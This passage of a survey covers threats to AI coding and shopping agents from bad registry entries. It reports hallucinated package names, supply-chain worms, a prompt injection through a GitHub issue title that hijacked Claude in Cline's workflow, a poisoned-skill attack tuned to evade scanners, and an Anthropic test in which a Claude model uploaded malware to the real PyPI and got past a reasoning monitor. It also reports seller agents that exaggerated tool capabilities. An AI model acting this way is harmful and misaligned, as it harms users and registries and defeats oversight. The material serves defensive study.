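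Small models that people run on their own computers show the same pattern at higher rates. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and let it try again whenever their detector flagged a package. The model still suggested a flagged package on 0% to 10% of routine tasks, and on 73% of prompts in the worst category, which they had written to make it invent package names. About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. Several were import names, such as `skimage` for scikit-image, that somebody had registered as separate packages. The detector flagged the existing packages because their metadata was thin, so some may be harmless.

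All these tests measured text that a model wrote, and Churilov explicitly excludes agents that can look things up. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports that coding agents with tools for checking packages invent fewer names, but still invent some. An agent that tries to install an invented package gets a 404 error and can search for the right one, but once an attacker has registered the name, the agent gets no error.

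### The names that every model invents

A name that one model produces once is of little use to an attacker, since the next user will probably never see it. Churilov therefore looked for names that all five models had invented, and found 104 (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm).

These 104 names are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the roughly 6,360 mentions of invented names, or 42%. They came up about 26 times each on average, compared with fewer than twice for the remaining names. More than half of the 104 differ from a registered package's name by a single character, so the models often invent the kind of name a typosquatter would choose.

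Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies make the same mistakes. The first is that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and all the companies train on much the same public text. The second is that models apply naming conventions where they don't hold. Four of the npm names, for example, follow a pattern from Ember, a web application framework that ships those modules only as parts of its main package. Neither cause is specific to one company, so a fix by one would not correct the others' models.

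The model use for the whole study cost about $1,160, or $11 for each of the 104 names that all five models invented. An attacker could spend less. The OpenAI and DeepSeek runs together cost about $105 and produced 344 names that both models had invented, which must include all 104. The attacker wouldn't know which of the 344 the other three models also invent, but registration is free, so they could register them all.

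### Who may claim a name

Registries have several rules that stop outsiders from registering some invented names. Most of these rules were written to guard against human typing errors and impostors.

PyPI normalises names by ignoring capital letters and treating hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character. Someone who gets only the punctuation wrong still reaches the right package, and nobody can register the variant separately. PyPI also keeps a list of prohibited names. Churilov sent an earlier, longer version of the shared list to PyPI's security staff, who replied that these two rules left 41 of the list's names open to registration but did not say which. Churilov has since corrected the list, so it is unknown how many of the present 88 PyPI names are open to registration.

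npm offers scopes. A scope is a prefix that begins with @ and belongs to one user or organisation, and only the owner can publish packages under it. The four Ember names are safe for this reason. The security firm Socket judged the other 12 npm names on the list registrable. Scopes protect a company's whole family of names at once, including those that a model will invent next year, but only if the model puts the prefix in.

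When npm removes malware, it can publish an empty package under the same name, called a security holding package. The name stays taken, and anyone who still requests it gets the harmless placeholder.

Names that an owner gives up are less well protected. Under PyPI's long-standing rule, deleting a project frees its name for anyone, although the new owner can't reuse the old file names. npm blocks reuse of a name for 24 hours after all versions of the package are removed, and never allows the same name and version number to be used twice. Neither registry's rules stop a stranger from taking over a name that old tutorials, and models trained on them, still recommend. Churilov's models suggested 15 npm packages that their owners have withdrawn, 14 of them before the models answered.

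### Do people register the invented names?

Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names had an owner by 7 November 2026, about six months after the models produced them. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of these packages. Of the other three, one had carried malware, and npm had replaced it with a placeholder. Another was empty, and its publisher described it as a reservation. The third, one of the 104 shared names, was also empty.

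On 30 April 2026, one day after reporting the shared names to PyPI and Socket, Churilov accidentally put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until November. This created a way to test whether attackers look out for such lists. If they do, they should have registered more of the published names than of similar unpublished ones. Before checking the registries, Churilov wrote down a plan to compare the 104 names with 128 that exactly four of the five models had invented, using only names that could be matched for length and frequency.

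Nobody had registered any of the 87 published names in this comparison, while people had registered 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The difference is −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5), so the data are compatible with no effect or a small one in either direction. With groups this small, the test had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

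The exposure was also fairly limited. People downloaded the archived copy 20 times, and one outsider copied the repository. Nobody knows whether any of them was an attacker. A list on the front page of a security news site might have a different effect. The attack also assumes that attackers run their own search, which the experiment did not test.

Registration does not reveal intent either. Defenders reserve names to keep attackers from using them, and researchers register them to see who tries to install them. Even a package recorded as malware may not come from an attacker. According to OpenSourceMalware, researchers hunting for bug bounties published between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public vulnerability database, from October 2024 to January 2025.

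Churilov found stronger evidence of past attacks. At least 23 package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Churilov calls such names natural targets because models continue to recommend them after the malware has gone, but this overstates the risk for the 13 on npm, where a placeholder now occupies each name. The other ten are on PyPI, and whether a new owner could claim them depends on PyPI's list of prohibited names, which Churilov could not see in full.

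### Unclaimed names in documentation

An invented package name becomes more dangerous when it appears in files that people copy. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces one such name, `react-codeshift`, which appears to blend the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. According to Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI package hallucination attacks*, it first appeared in a single upload of 47 AI-written skill files (instructions that teach an agent to do a particular job). People copied, adapted and translated the files without checking the command, and the name reached 237 code repositories. Eriksen registered it on npm with an empty package on 14 January 2026, and agents soon began downloading it.

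The Israeli start-up Pandex looked for the same weakness in official documentation. Its study, which the press reported in early September 2026, concerned `llms.txt`, a file that a website can publish to give language models a short guide to its contents. Common Crawl explains that a model can read this file instead of the site's HTML. On software sites, the file often includes installation commands.

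Pandex scanned 6,214 live domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 such files, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. On 120 sites, or about 2% of the domains, a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 237 bad references, spread over six package registries as well as expired domains and abandoned hosting addresses. Some packages had moved or changed names, some had never been released, some names were misspelled, and AI may have invented others.

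The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that only reported back when somebody installed them. Tom's Hardware says that the first report arrived after four minutes. One came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation. Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that these records showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, had been involved.

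This is the best evidence so far that agents doing ordinary work inside real companies will install a package from a name that anyone could have registered. But the press accounts don't report how many agents read the same instructions without installing anything, so the study gives no value for a, the share of agents that act on a bad entry. A record that an agent started an installation doesn't show whether a person approved it first. The wrong command may also have appeared elsewhere in the vendor's documentation, so some agents could have found it without opening `llms.txt`.

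That last possibility matters, because hardly anyone reads most of these files. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 28% of the domains it studied publish one. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of the data, only about 1,100 of the roughly 38,000 domains with a valid file had any request for it, and coding agents made 10% of those requests. A wrong package name in an average company's file will probably never do any harm, but one in the instructions for a popular programming tool can mislead an agent within minutes.

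Pandex had no bad intentions, but Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found one name that somebody had already claimed for a package containing real malware.

In another case, the attacker was an AI model. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Claude, during a security test by Anthropic, found a document with instructions for developers to install a Python package that was missing from PyPI. Claude created an email address, opened an account and uploaded a malicious package with that name to the real, public registry. Fifteen systems outside the test downloaded it in the hour or so before it disappeared. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July 2026, and by September outsiders had identified the package, as Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14*.

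At least one of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs and examines packages from PyPI. A new package is therefore likely to get some downloads whatever its name, and a download count alone is poor evidence that agents or developers fell for it. The same caution applies to the 168,000 downloads of an npm package that OpenSourceMalware presents as a slopsquatting attack, and which was still online after people had reported it. Pandex's records of the programs behind each installation are more informative than download counts.

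### How large the threat is

By the yardstick from the first section, an unregistered package name is close to ideal for an attacker. The insertion cost C is an account and a few dollars of model use, and r is practically 1, as with any lookup by exact name. It is uncertain how many agents request the name each day, how many of those install the package, and how long the package stays in the registry.

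In Churilov's counts, one of the 104 shared names came up about once in every 7,700 answers, and one of the other names about once in 119,000. Suppose people make a million comparable requests a day, one mention in ten leads to an installation, and the package survives for five days. The attacker would then get roughly 65 installations from one of the shared names and four from one of the others. The million requests and the one in ten are invented, and real requests may look more like the BigCodeBench tasks, where models hardly ever went wrong. The ratio between the two results is more reliable, and it means that most invented names are barely worth an attacker's time.

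The low registration rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. An experienced attacker would ignore most of the 2,282 names, so one would expect a rate of 1% across all of them even if attackers were actively slopsquatting. The shared names are a fairer test, and the result is still reassuring. Only one of the 104 was registered in six months, and that package was empty. Registry rules blocked some of those names but not others, and nobody put malware under any of them.

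One plausible reason is that attackers have better options. A stolen account gives them a package that people already use, whereas a package under an invented name is installed only if a model happens to produce that name. That balance could shift if agents install more packages without supervision, since requests for invented names would rise while registering one would take no more effort than before. The registration figures would not reveal such a change in advance, because they only record what attackers have already done, and a single package under a well-chosen name would barely change them.

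Missing packages named in documentation currently look like a more serious problem than names invented by models. A model invents a given name only now and then, but a wrong command in a popular guide sends every agent that follows it to the same missing package until someone corrects the page. The field evidence supports this. Eriksen and Pandex both recorded installations soon after they claimed such names, while Churilov's study contains no installations. Errors in documentation are also easier to fix, because a vendor can look up every package in its own instructions and correct or register the missing ones, whereas nobody can register every name that a model might invent.

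## Malicious and hijacked entries in package, tool and skill registries

Most hostile packages are listed in the registry under names that exist, and they install without an error. An attacker either uploads a new package containing malware or takes over one that people already use. Either way, the code runs for an agent just as it would for a person. An attacker can also mislead an agent before it installs anything, using only the text of a description or README file. Registries of skills and tools for agents are especially vulnerable to this because they publish text for models to follow.

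### New packages that carry malware

Toda and Mori (2026), in *CHASE*, analyze a typical malicious package from PyPI, whose name differed from "ethereum" by one letter. When someone installed the package, its set-up script checked for Windows, then decrypted and ran hidden code that fetched more code from a website. The upload contained only a downloader, so the attacker could change the rest of the malware at any time without changing the registry entry. An older study that Toda and Mori cite found that 87.6% of malicious packages run their payload during installation or when a program first imports them.

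A malicious package can go unnoticed for years. One that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud appeared on PyPI in March 2021, and nobody exposed it until November 2024. By then it had 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day, and this low traffic may partly explain why it lasted so long. Other attackers upload malware in bulk, and in March 2024 a flood of typosquatting packages forced PyPI to suspend new uploads temporarily.

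In *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to a surge in attacks on open-source software, and that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like. Toda and Mori suggest this will likely make some scanners less reliable, because they use a package's metadata as a clue and a language model can write a plausible description for a package whose only purpose is theft.

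### How attackers take over trusted packages

When an attacker hijacks a package, its existing users get the malicious version the next time they update. The attacker usually needs a publishing token, a long string that lets software upload new versions without a password.

In September 2025 a worm began to steal such tokens automatically. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that it had infected at least 187 npm packages, including several from the security company CrowdStrike. The worm, known as Shai-Hulud, took credentials from developers who installed an infected package and posted them in public GitHub repositories. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, describes the cycle that later versions follow:

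1. A developer or a build server installs an infected package, and a script in it downloads and runs the main payload.
2. The payload searches the machine for npm tokens, GitHub tokens and cloud keys. It looks in particular for npm tokens that can publish without a second login factor.
3. It adds itself to every package that those tokens can reach and publishes new versions.
4. Somebody installs one of the new versions, and the cycle starts again.

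Once the attacker has infected the first package, the attack spreads without any further action on their part. A second wave in November 2025 hit packages from Zapier, PostHog and Postman. According to CyberScoop, the security firm Wiz estimated that some of the affected packages are present in about 27% of cloud and code environments. That figure includes environments that use any version of the packages, and many of them will never have received an infected one. However, Wiz saw several environments that had downloaded an infected version before npm removed it.

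Attackers can also compromise a package through the project's build system, the servers that test its code and package each release. In December 2024, a flaw in such a system let someone add a cryptocurrency miner to Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package on PyPI. The best-documented recent case is TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. One of them gets more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

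Linsley (2026) explains in *Postmortem* that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, without stealing an npm token. The attacker combined three weaknesses. First, TanStack's GitHub project automatically ran a job on code changes proposed by strangers and gave it more privileges than a stranger's code should have. Second, that job shared a cache with the project's own builds, so the attacker could plant files there. Third, once a genuine build loaded those files, the attacker's code could read the build server's memory, and it copied the short-lived credential that the server uses to identify itself to npm. The malware was therefore published under TanStack's real identity, as Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* notes.

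A researcher at the security company StepSecurity raised the alarm within 20 minutes. A package with 12 million weekly downloads is downloaded about 24,000 times in that period. Many of those downloads are of a specific older version and would have been safe, but the figure suggests how much damage an attacker can do before even a very fast response.

The TanStack attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which began on 29 April, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Akamai reported that repositories that appeared to contain the worm's source code turned up on GitHub the day after the attack, so other attackers could adapt it. According to Unit 42, someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account on 1 June to skip code review and infect at least 32 packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

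A variant called ChainDrop followed in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300 on the same day. The higher figure may be a count of package versions, since a worm often publishes several for each package.

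In September, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) described a worm that had spread to npm and PyPI at the same time. The worm waited until someone ran the package's code in the ordinary way, so turning off installation scripts, a precaution many developers take, would not have stopped it.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is a coding agent that developers install from npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program. According to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the release differed from the previous one by a single added instruction, which installed another program, OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30. Deprecation adds a warning, but anyone can still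 install the version by specifying its number. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads over those eight hours.

The theft exploited an AI agent. In December 2025 Cline had set up a GitHub workflow in which Claude read each new bug report and wrote a first response. The researcher Adnan Khan found that the workflow gave Claude far too many permissions (cited in The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone with a GitHub account could hide an instruction in the title of a bug report and get Claude to run commands, which could expose the credentials that Cline used for its releases.

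According to Snyk's timeline, Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January and disclosed it publicly on 9 February, and Cline then fixed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline replaced its credentials over the next two days but failed to revoke one npm token properly, and the attacker used that token to publish the bad release six days later. Cline's nightly builds had shown suspicious cache failures from 31 January to 3 February, so somebody may have been exploiting the weakness before Khan went public. According to the account LWN summarises, the attacker obtained the token through the title of a bug report.

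In this case, hostile text that misled one agent led to a bad registry entry for another. People disagree about how serious the result was. The 4,000 downloads put OpenClaw, an AI agent with full system access, on machines whose owners had not asked for it, and the attacker could have installed anything else in the same way. However, Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and that the release delivered no malicious code. The OSV advisory rates the severity as low.

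### Worms that target coding agents

Some worms now alter the coding agents they find on a developer's machine. Antipov (2026), in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, describes SANDWORM_MODE, an npm worm that steals developers' keys and spreads through AI coding assistants. It adds a fake MCP server to tools such as Claude and Cursor. This server can keep sending the agent false tool descriptions and results after the developer deletes the infected package.

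The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign did something similar in May 2026, in a wave of more than 600 malicious npm packages. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* reports that the malware had new ways to stay on a machine that targeted Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. Anyone cleaning up after such an infection has to check the agent's settings as well as the installed packages.

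### Entries written for a model to follow

Agent skills consist mainly of written instructions, unlike packages, whose descriptions are secondary to their code. A skill might tell the agent which libraries a team prefers, how to name files or which commands to run before a release, and some skills include scripts. Filtering out every instruction would make a skill useless, so registry operators have to judge whether the instructions are good.

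Tools that agents reach through MCP raise a milder version of the same problem. The model has to read a tool's description to know when to call it, and in a tool poisoning attack the description contains hostile instructions. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares how much authority several AI vendors' documents say each kind of text should have. Tool definitions from the developer rank high, while MCP tool descriptions rank at the bottom with web pages and search results. *SoK* doesn't list skills, but a skill that a user installs most resembles what it calls user-level customisation, which ranks equally with the user's own messages. If models treat skills that way, a poisoned skill has far more authority than a poisoned package description.

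An installed skill also affects every task for which the agent loads it, not just one task as an instruction in a search result does. References to the nonexistent npm package that Eriksen traced spread by accident through copied skill files, and an attacker could deliberately spread malicious instructions the same way.

### Dependency Steering

*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a poisoned skill can make a model recommend a package the attacker chose, an attack the paper calls Dependency Steering. The attacker can only edit a skill that the user then installs, and can't change the model, its training data or the user's request.

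Let M be the model, S the skill, q an ordinary programming task from a set Q, and p the attacker's package. Deps(y) is the set of packages that an answer y imports, installs or lists as requirements. The success measure is the average chance that p is among them:

**THR(S) = (1/|Q|) × Σ P[p ∈ Deps(M(S, q))]**, summed over all tasks q in Q

In the simplest version of the attack, the skill openly recommends the package. The more elaborate version uses other language models to improve the wording over ten rounds. One model writes a passage in the style of a company security policy and inserts it into the skill. The target model then does programming tasks with that skill loaded, and a scoring model rates how fully each answer adopts the package, from only mentioning it (low) to including an installation command and working code (high). Another model records which arguments worked for later attempts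 to reuse.

The main tests used tasks that would normally call for `requests`, the usual Python library for fetching web pages. The attacker's package had an invented name similar to `requests`. Liu and colleagues held out a tenth of the tasks from the optimisation for the final measurements. For comparison, the first column below gives the rate of invented package names with a harmless skill.

| Model | Invented names, harmless skill | Open recommendation | Optimised skill, AI-written tasks | Optimised skill, Stack Overflow tasks |
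|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 13.8% | 11.7% | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 7.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.6% | 66.7% | 89.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0% | 61.3% | 93.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0% | 87.5% | 100% | 62.1% |

The first three columns use the same AI-written tasks, and the models that invented the fewest packages by themselves on those tasks were the easiest to steer. Better coding models probably follow a skill's instructions more faithfully, which helps honest authors and attackers alike. The rates are much lower on tasks from real Stack Overflow questions, which are probably closer to everyday use. Judging by the percentages, each test set had only a few dozen tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

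When the attacker's package had a misspelled version of the name `requests`, openly recommending it worked in 0% to 14% of tasks, because the models tended to correct the spelling. The optimised skills got the misspelled name into 61% to 100% of answers. A skill tuned on one model often worked on others, with success rates above 80% for many pairs of Qwen models.

The attack was somewhat less effective in longer skills. Its success rate against the 14B Qwen model dropped from 93.6% to 58.1% in a medium-length skill, but against the largest model it dropped only from 100% to 93.8%, even in a long skill.

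Liu and colleagues then ran the poisoned skills through eight scanner set-ups. Five found nothing, and a sixth rated the skills as low risk. Only Snyk's red-teaming tool and SandyClaw, a commercial product that runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors its behaviour, classed them as malicious. When the researchers fed these two tools' findings back into the optimisation, Snyk's tool reported no issues and SandyClaw downgraded its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revised skill still worked in 65.5% of tasks against the 7B Qwen model, down from 89.7%.

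The paper's main success rates come from a setting that did not reward disguise and allowed the skill to name the package outright, although the paper presents the attack as stealthy. In separate tests of hiding the name, splitting it into pieces hardly reduced the success rate, but removing or heavily obscuring it reduced the rate to zero. A skill registry could therefore defend against the attack by having a model extract every package that a skill recommends, including names split into pieces, and then checking each package's age and owner.

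All five models are small enough to run on a company's own hardware, and the newest commercial agents may behave differently. Liu and colleagues also measured only what the models wrote and did not let them install anything. An agent that looked up the package before installing it might notice that the package was new and had few users, or might trust the skill over the registry.

### A Claude model publishes malware on PyPI

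The upload to PyPI during an Anthropic security test, mentioned in the previous section, is a documented case of an agent poisoning a public registry. Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Claude planned to publish malware under the name of a missing package that the company's set-up instructions called for, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Getting an account took most of the session. PyPI requires an email address and blocks many disposable email services, and the first email services Claude tried required a phone number. Claude looked for a free number, then tried to obtain money to pay for one, and finally found a disposable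 email service that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic's fuller assessment of September 2026 reports that Claude settled on the plan within its first 70 actions and published the package after about 1,400. A person might well have given up long before that. Registration checks that work mainly by being tedious are a weaker obstacle when the attacker is an agent that can keep trying for hours.

Claude published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its own credentials during the check, and Claude used them to get into the company's live database. PyPI's automatic systems removed the package, and Claude was preparing another one when the session ran out of time.

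Anthropic's explanation changed between the two reports. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. The September assessment concludes that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, Claude had clearly said that the system was real for only about 1% of its actions. Early on, it had noted that an upload to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", then decided that the internet it could reach was probably fake.

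The researchers also replayed the moment before Claude committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. Claude acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but it continued with the upload in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. Claude abandoned its original plan every time only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

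A reminder about which systems were in scope also worked best when it was recent. Claude stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models, which the company says would have blocked the attack. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed it, because the monitor also accepted Claude's insistence that the environment was simulated. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do it on the real internet.

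### Scanning, reporting and removal

Because PyPI and npm don't review a new user's first upload, most detection happens after a package is public. Security companies watch for new releases, install them in isolated environments and report what they find. Outsiders did this in the TanStack case, and they also contribute to shared databases of known malware. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), for example, draws on Amazon's scanning service and GitHub.

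Such databases can be slow. Both OSV records for the bad Cline release give a publication time of 15:17 UTC on 19 February, nearly 52 hours after the upload and almost two days after Cline had replaced it. An agent that checked OSV before installing Cline on 17 February would have found no warning. The records help people check afterwards whether they installed a bad version.

PyPI accepts malware reports and can quarantine a suspicious project. Quarantine hides the project from installers and stops its owner from changing it, but keeps the files so that an administrator can investigate and restore the project if the report was wrong.

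Toda and Mori cite a survey in which people who run package registries named false alarms as a major barrier to more automatic scanning. Their own scanner, CHASE, uses several language models that divide the work of decoding hidden code and checking suspicious web addresses. In a test on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless PyPI packages, it caught 98.4% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged two of the harmless ones (0.08%). It took a median of 4.5 minutes per package on a single graphics processor.

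Even with that error rate, a large share of alarms could be false on a real registry, where malware is much rarer than one package in six. If one upload in 1,000 were malicious, then out of 100,000 uploads CHASE would catch about 98 of the 100 malicious packages and flag about 80 harmless ones, so almost half of its alarms would be false. That would be manageable if flagged packages were quarantined for human review, but not if they were deleted automatically. The malicious packages in the test came from a public collection of known malware, so CHASE might do worse against attacks that nobody has caught yet.

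The time that bad entries stay up varies enormously:

| Entry | How it got in | Time | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credential stealer, PyPI | New package | More than three and a half years until discovery | 37,100 downloads |
| Cline 2.3.0, npm | Stolen token | About 8 hours until replacement | About 4,000 downloads |
| Claude's package, PyPI | New package | About 1 hour until removal | 15 systems |
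| TanStack, npm | Build system | Under 20 minutes until public detection | 42 packages |

These four cases can't give an average survival time, because any such list omits malware that nobody has found. They do show why survival time means little without the number of daily lookups, q in the yardstick. The bad Cline release got about 500 downloads an hour, and at that rate it would have passed the credential stealer's total in just over three days. A hijacked popular package does most of its harm in the first hours, so faster detection helps a great deal. An obscure new package does its harm slowly, and the problem is getting anyone to inspect it.

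## Product catalogues and entries that compete for an agent's choice

A seller can profit from a false entry without malware or a stolen account. When an agent chooses among several entries, the seller only has to write something in its own description that sways the choice. Entries compete this way most obviously in shops, but also in package indexes and tool directories, where some of the best experiments took place.

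### How listings reach a shopping agent

ChatGPT builds its list of merchants from product data that merchants or third-party providers supply, according to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. It ranks merchants by factors such as availability, price, quality and whether they make the product or are its main seller. It includes Shopify shops automatically. OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* adds that Target, Best Buy and other large retailers have connected their catalogues. A separate shopping research mode reads product pages directly. OpenAI says this mode avoids spammy sites but can get prices and availability wrong.

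Merchants can also send OpenAI a feed, a file with one row per product. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires nine product fields and two about countries, and the merchant fills in all of them. The rules for the feed mostly concern form:

| Field | Rule | A false value that fits the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Required, plain text, ideally under 5,000 characters | Any fluent claim |
| Brand and seller name | Required, no placeholders | Another company's name |
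| Availability | Required, one of five set values | "In stock" for a product that has sold out |
| Condition | Optional, and a blank may count as new | A blank for a used product |
| Product code (GTIN) | Optional, with a valid check digit | A code copied from a genuine product |

The check digit catches most typing errors, but a format rule like this proves little about an entry, because anyone can copy a valid code from a real product's packaging. In the schema's example, 09506000134352, the last digit depends on the other thirteen. Multiplying those thirteen by 3 and 1 alternately, starting from the right, and adding the results gives 78. The last digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten, so it is 2.

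Checks on a seller's identity would make it harder to open a fake shop, but they would do less against an established seller willing to lie under its own name. Such a seller already has a listing, so the insertion cost C of a false sentence is a minute's work plus the risk of getting caught.

### What a position, a badge or a sentence is worth

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to choose one product for a typical buyer. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with random positions and badges and small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts.

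All three models favoured products in the top row, but the best column varied by model. A product that Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and they still favoured certain positions when they received the products as a plain data list.

The shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Only the shop can award the badge, so the models were right to treat it differently from the seller's own praise. But this helps only if they can tell a real badge from a fake, and fake page elements have fooled browsing agents before.

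Allouah and colleagues also had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. They ran 200 trials before and after each rewrite. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

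Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of a single sentence in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price in steps. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model still chooses the product at a price premium of g, the sentence is worth

**PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½**

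For GPT-4o, adding "Recommended by audio experts" to the description of a pair of headphones was worth 19.8% of the price. "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair, and "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product nearly 100% of the time whether the added sentence was the best-seller claim or a neutral one, so a test at equal prices would have missed the difference between them.

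The same sentences affected other models differently. Claude Sonnet would pay only 1.8% more for the best-seller and 1.6% more for the experts' choice. Most of the models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the method. The study treated every sentence as true, but the models had no way to check, so a false claim about 10,000 customers would have been indistinguishable from a true one.

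### Sellers that exaggerate about themselves

These experiments changed one listing at a time. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let every seller keep rewriting its listing. They took 20 real tools from Apify, an online tool store, of which ten collect data from Amazon and ten from Instagram. They ran each tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 fields it returned, such as the price or the number of followers. This gave 360 questions per platform and a record of which tools could answer each one.

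Each tool then got a seller agent, whose only instruction was to get the tool selected more often. The seller saw a sample of the tool's output, all current descriptions and how often each tool had been chosen. It could rewrite its tool's 300-character description before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they saw only the descriptions.

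Tang and colleagues measured dishonesty and inaccuracy separately. For dishonesty, they counted the fields that a description claims but that were missing from the sample the seller saw, because the seller's own evidence contradicts those claims. For inaccuracy, they counted the claimed fields that the tool returns for fewer than half of the targets, regardless of what the seller knew.

All five seller models ended up claiming fields that their tools did not reliably return. Four of them averaged at most 0.8 dishonest claims per description by the final round, and buyers succeeded about as often as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7 on Amazon. Its sellers also copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike, and the buyers mostly chose whichever tool came first in the list. The rate at which buyers found a tool that could answer the question fell from 88% to 89% with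 the original Amazon descriptions to between 29% and 31%, barely better than the 28% expected from choosing at random. The best tool's share of selections dropped from about 63% to 11%.

The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly after a sentence was added to their instructions telling them to claim only what their tools returned. In a real market, the vendor writes those instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish, next to each tool's description, their own records of what the tool returns. A platform that runs the tools can do this easily, but a shop can't test every mattress, and no test today can confirm that a developer will still maintain a library next year.

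### Claims about a rival's product

A seller can also win by making a competitor look worse. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr studied this in the 2025 conference paper *Adversarial search engine optimization for large language models*. As Buecheler and colleagues summarise it, carefully written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit those of its competitors. Each seller had a reason to attack, but as more of them did, the assistants recommended everyone's products less often.

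Those experiments relied on planted instructions, which can still work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested a provider that controls only the text about its own product and knows nothing about the user. The text told a GPT-5 assistant to promote the product, tailor the pitch to what it knew about the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. Acceptance of the product rose by 34 to 77 percentage points on average across three test environments. The users were AI models, however, and real people may be harder to persuade.

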